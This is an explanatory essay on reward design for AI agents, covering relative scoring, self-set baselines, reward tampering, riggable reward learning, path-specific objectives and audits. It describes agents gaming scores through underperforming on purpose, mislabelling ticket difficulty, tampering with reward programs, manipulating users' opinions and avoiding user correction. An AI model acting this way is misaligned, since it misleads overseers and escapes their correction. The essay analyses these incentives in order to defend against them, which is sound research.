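Comparing agents with one another removes the effect of conditions they all share, such as a software update that makes every ticket harder. It also gives each agent a reason to want the others to do badly. Around 1990, the economists Edward Lazear, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy warned that basing people's pay on how they compare with their co-workers could lead them to undermine those co-workers.

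Suppose the company scores each of two support agents on its own resolution rate minus the other's. If one agent finds a fix for a common fault and shares it, the other's rate might rise by 10 percentage points, which lowers the first agent's score by the same amount. Keeping the fix secret avoids this loss, but the company resolves fewer tickets. A comparison group that the agent never deals with, such as agents in another company, would not create this incentive, but it would also face fewer of the same conditions.

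A standard based on the agent's own record raises a different problem. Suppose the company sets the expected rate at whatever the agent achieves in its first month, then scores the next 11 months against it. Over the year the agent earns

Σ (Gₘ − G₁), for months m = 2 to 12,

where Gₘ is its resolution rate in month m. Every point it loses in the first month adds 11 points later. An agent that resolves 60% all year scores zero, while one that resolves 50% in the first month and 60% afterwards scores 1.1, although it has helped fewer customers. The incentive arises only if training treats the year as a single run, or if the agent plans that far ahead.

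Updating the standard every month does not fully solve this. If each month's score is the change since the previous month, the scores add up to the last month's rate minus the starting rate, so poor service in between does not lower the agent's total. If the company also rewards improvements without penalising declines, an agent that alternates between 50% and 60% earns 0.1 every second month, while one that stays at 60% earns nothing after its first improvement.

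A baseline used only in the update does not create these incentives, because the average update is still ∇E[G], the direction that raises the expected return. A poor month lowers the return, and the agent gains nothing from it later because every action in the next month looks better by the same amount.

The protection depends on the baseline not varying with the action being judged. If the agent's label ℓ determines the baseline b(ℓ), the average update for the choice of label is

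∇E[G] − ∇E[b(ℓ)],

because the term that normally averages zero is now Σ b(ℓ)∇π(ℓ), which is the gradient of the expected baseline. Training then teaches the agent to choose labels with low baselines, just as if the company had put the adjustment in the reward. For the agent's later actions, such as its reply to the customer, the same baseline is harmless, because by then the label is a fixed part of the situation. A developer can therefore use the label in the baseline for the replies and leave it out of the baseline for the label itself.

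A model that writes its own practice problems has still more control over difficulty. A developer might reward it for problems that a second model solves about half the time, since problems that are always or never solved teach little. But a question about the result of a hidden coin toss also has a 50% pass rate, so it would earn the full reward forever while teaching nothing. Rewarding the first model for how much the second improves on a separate test would exclude coin tosses, but measuring that improvement takes far more computing, and the result is noisy.

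### Finding unwanted incentives with a causal diagram

Even with a fair standard, some ways of raising a score should earn no reward. A support agent can improve its customer rating by fixing the fault, or by flattering the customer and begging for five stars. It influences the rating either way, so an indicator is not a good reward just because the system can influence it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) looks for such unwanted routes with the causal influence diagrams introduced at the start. A system can gain by changing a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to its reward, but even then the diagram alone cannot show that it would gain. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) frames the underlying question as whether the system's choice of effect on that variable would matter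 to its reward if it could make that choice separately from its other effects.

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the program that computes the reward mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by. The grid also has two squares that change the reward when the agent steps on them. One reverses the sign of the reward for rocks, and the other does the same for diamonds. An agent that maximises its total reward will set both rewards to +1 and collect everything.

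In the diagram, one chain runs from the agent's action through the positions of the objects to the reward, and another runs through the reward program. The user wants the agent to earn reward only by moving the objects. For the support agent, the unwanted chain runs from the label it sets through the expected rate to its score. Having someone else set the label after reading only the customer's first message removes that chain. The chain through the customer's mood is harder to remove, because good service also improves the mood.

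One remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans with the current reward program, even if that program later changes. This removes the direct gain from stepping on the special squares, but whether the agent avoids correction then depends on how it plans. If it expects its later self to follow a corrected program, it has a reason to prevent the correction, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though it would always follow the current program, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

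These results assume, among other things, that the reward program affects only the agent. If other people or systems could read the program, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

### Learning what to reward

Many systems learn their reward from people, and those that act while still learning may be able to influence what they learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the first parent's answer as final. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 to the child and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is assumed to be easier.

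If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. If both parents would always give the same answer, the child can only discover it. The process is then *uninfluenceable*, which means that the probability of each reward function R, given everything that has happened, has the form

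P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) · P(world | history),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds. What the system does can provide evidence about which world it is in, but cannot change which reward is right in that world.

In an intermediate case, each parent is independently as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", so the odds are the same whichever one the child asks. The child cannot push the average result towards banking, so the process is *unriggable*, but the answer may still depend on whom the child asks.

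Armstrong and colleagues trained a simple agent on a grid containing a father, a mother, money representing banking and a stethoscope representing medicine. They took the mother's answer as correct, and each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Without an answer, its learning rule gave banking a 50% chance of being right, so going straight to the money had an expected reward of 4.9. By the correct standard, it earned −0.1. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. By the correct standard, it then averaged 2.45, when it could have averaged 5.0 by asking the mother.

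The remedy is to reward the agent according to the answer a fixed default policy would have received. In this example, the default policy is to walk to the mother. An agent trained this way can predict that the mother would say "doctor", and it goes straight to the stethoscope for a reward of 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to rewarding a system by the instructions someone *would* have put in an envelope if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still put its own instructions in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so.

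The experiments are tiny, and the agent knew exactly how each parent would answer or how likely each answer was. The main practical drawback is that the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues add that a system judged by a hypothetical answer may ignore a real correction if it predicts people would not have made that correction in the hypothetical case. An uninfluenceable process also does not rule out harmful ways of learning faster, such as interrogating the user.

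### Leaving out one route to the reward

Sometimes a system has to affect something that its designers don't want it to exploit. For example, a recommender cannot show people posts without having some effect on their opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training such a system only on the effects that do not pass through the sensitive variable, in this case people's opinions. They call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to say which of its values are good and manipulating it can easily cause harm.

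Suppose a calm post gets a click 30% of the time and leaves the user's opinions unchanged. An angry post gets a click only 25% of the time, but it changes the user's opinions so that the next ten posts each get a click 40% of the time instead of 30%. If all clicks count, the angry post is worth 0.25 + 10 × 0.40 = 4.25 and the calm one 0.30 + 10 × 0.30 = 3.30. A *path-specific objective* calculates later clicks using the opinions the user would have had under a default action. If the default action leaves opinions unchanged, the angry post is worth 0.25 + 10 × 0.30 = 3.25, less than the calm post's 3.30, so the recommender chooses the calm post.

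Choosing the default is the hard part. Designers can freeze opinions at their starting values, as in the model of the original user's preferences described at the start, assume a rule for how opinions change naturally, or simulate what a trusted recommender would have done. Farquhar and colleagues consider the simulation the most principled option, but it requires a good model of how people change. Experiments alone cannot measure the quantities in the objective, except for effects within a single step, so designers have to rely on a simulator or further assumptions.

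Under this objective, the system can still respond to changes it did not seek. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long path is worth 1, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path.

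Removing a system's incentive to influence a variable may not prevent the harm. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender will show people topics they already like, which strengthens those tastes even if it has no incentive to do so. The method is safe only if the delicate variable, here users' preferences, can withstand such unintended pressure, which is difficult to prove.

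### What the defences cost

The simplest way to protect the difficulty label is to have someone other than the agent set it before the agent starts. The labeller should not see the agent's notes, because an agent could describe a simple fault as a complicated one. A separate model that reads only the customer's first message will make mistakes, since some problems look easy and turn out to be hard. The table assumes that half the tickets are easy and that the separate model labels 90% of each type correctly. The variance determines how many tickets are needed to compare two agents.

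| Who sets the difficulty | Variance per ticket | Tickets needed | Gain from calling an easy ticket hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, if honest | 0.200 | 100 | 0.4 |
| A separate model, in advance | 0.214 | 107 | None |
| Nobody (always subtract 60%) | 0.240 | 120 | None |

Independent labels therefore require only 7% more tickets than perfect ones, and they remove a possible gain of 0.4. Using no labels requires only 20% more tickets than perfect labels, so the company may prefer to use none if it assigns tickets at random. Without random assignment, an agent that gets 70% hard tickets would score −0.08 solely because of that mix, and the separate model's labels would raise this to about −0.03.

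Audits are useful when only the agent has enough information to judge difficulty. If two agents each get 1,000 tickets at random, the shares they mark as hard should differ by only a few percentage points. An agent that mislabels a tenth of its easy tickets marks 55% as hard instead of 50%, a difference of 2.2 standard errors. Its score rises by 0.02, which is only one standard error, so auditing the labels can expose the cheating more easily than comparing scores. The company could also require every agent to mark exactly half its tickets as hard. The total subtracted would then be the same however the agent used the labels, so mislabelling could not raise its score. But the labels would no longer compensate an agent that happened to get a hard batch.

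Checking individual labels works without random assignment, but penalties must be large to deter false labels. If reviewers check 5% of tickets and correct the wrong labels they find, a false label still gains 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 on average. The penalty for getting caught must therefore exceed 0.38 / 0.05 = 7.6, more than the value of resolving seven tickets. With a penalty that large, reviewers' mistakes matter too, and agents will learn to mark doubtful tickets as easy.

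The best protection against choosing easy cases is to score a group that the system cannot select. Dranove and colleagues studied all heart-attack patients for this reason, because a heart attack is an emergency and nearly all patients stay at the hospital where they first arrive. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that surgeons there changed whom they operated on, though they also thought those reports too crude to have much effect of any kind. Scoring the whole group makes the signal weaker. About 13% of elderly heart-attack patients had bypass surgery within a year, so an improvement that saved 1 in 100 of those who had it would lower the whole group's death rate by 0.13 percentage points, from a base of 33%.

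A standard fixed in advance can also go out of date, sometimes because of the system itself. If a support agent's clear answers teach customers to solve easy problems on their own, the tickets that still arrive will be harder, and judging the agent by last year's expected rates will penalise it for its success. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, call such effects *exogenous feedback*. One of their examples is a news recommender that leads editors to write more sensational headlines, although its designers had treated the supply of articles as fixed.

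Lambert and colleagues argue that designers cannot reliably predict such effects, so they should record what the system optimises, what they assumed about its surroundings, and how both change after release. These "Reward Reports" do not remove any incentive by themselves, and someone has to keep them up to date while the system runs. For the support agent, the most useful entry might be the resolution rate of human staff on a random sample of each month's tickets, which would show whether the tickets had become harder. The company would have to keep paying people to answer that sample.
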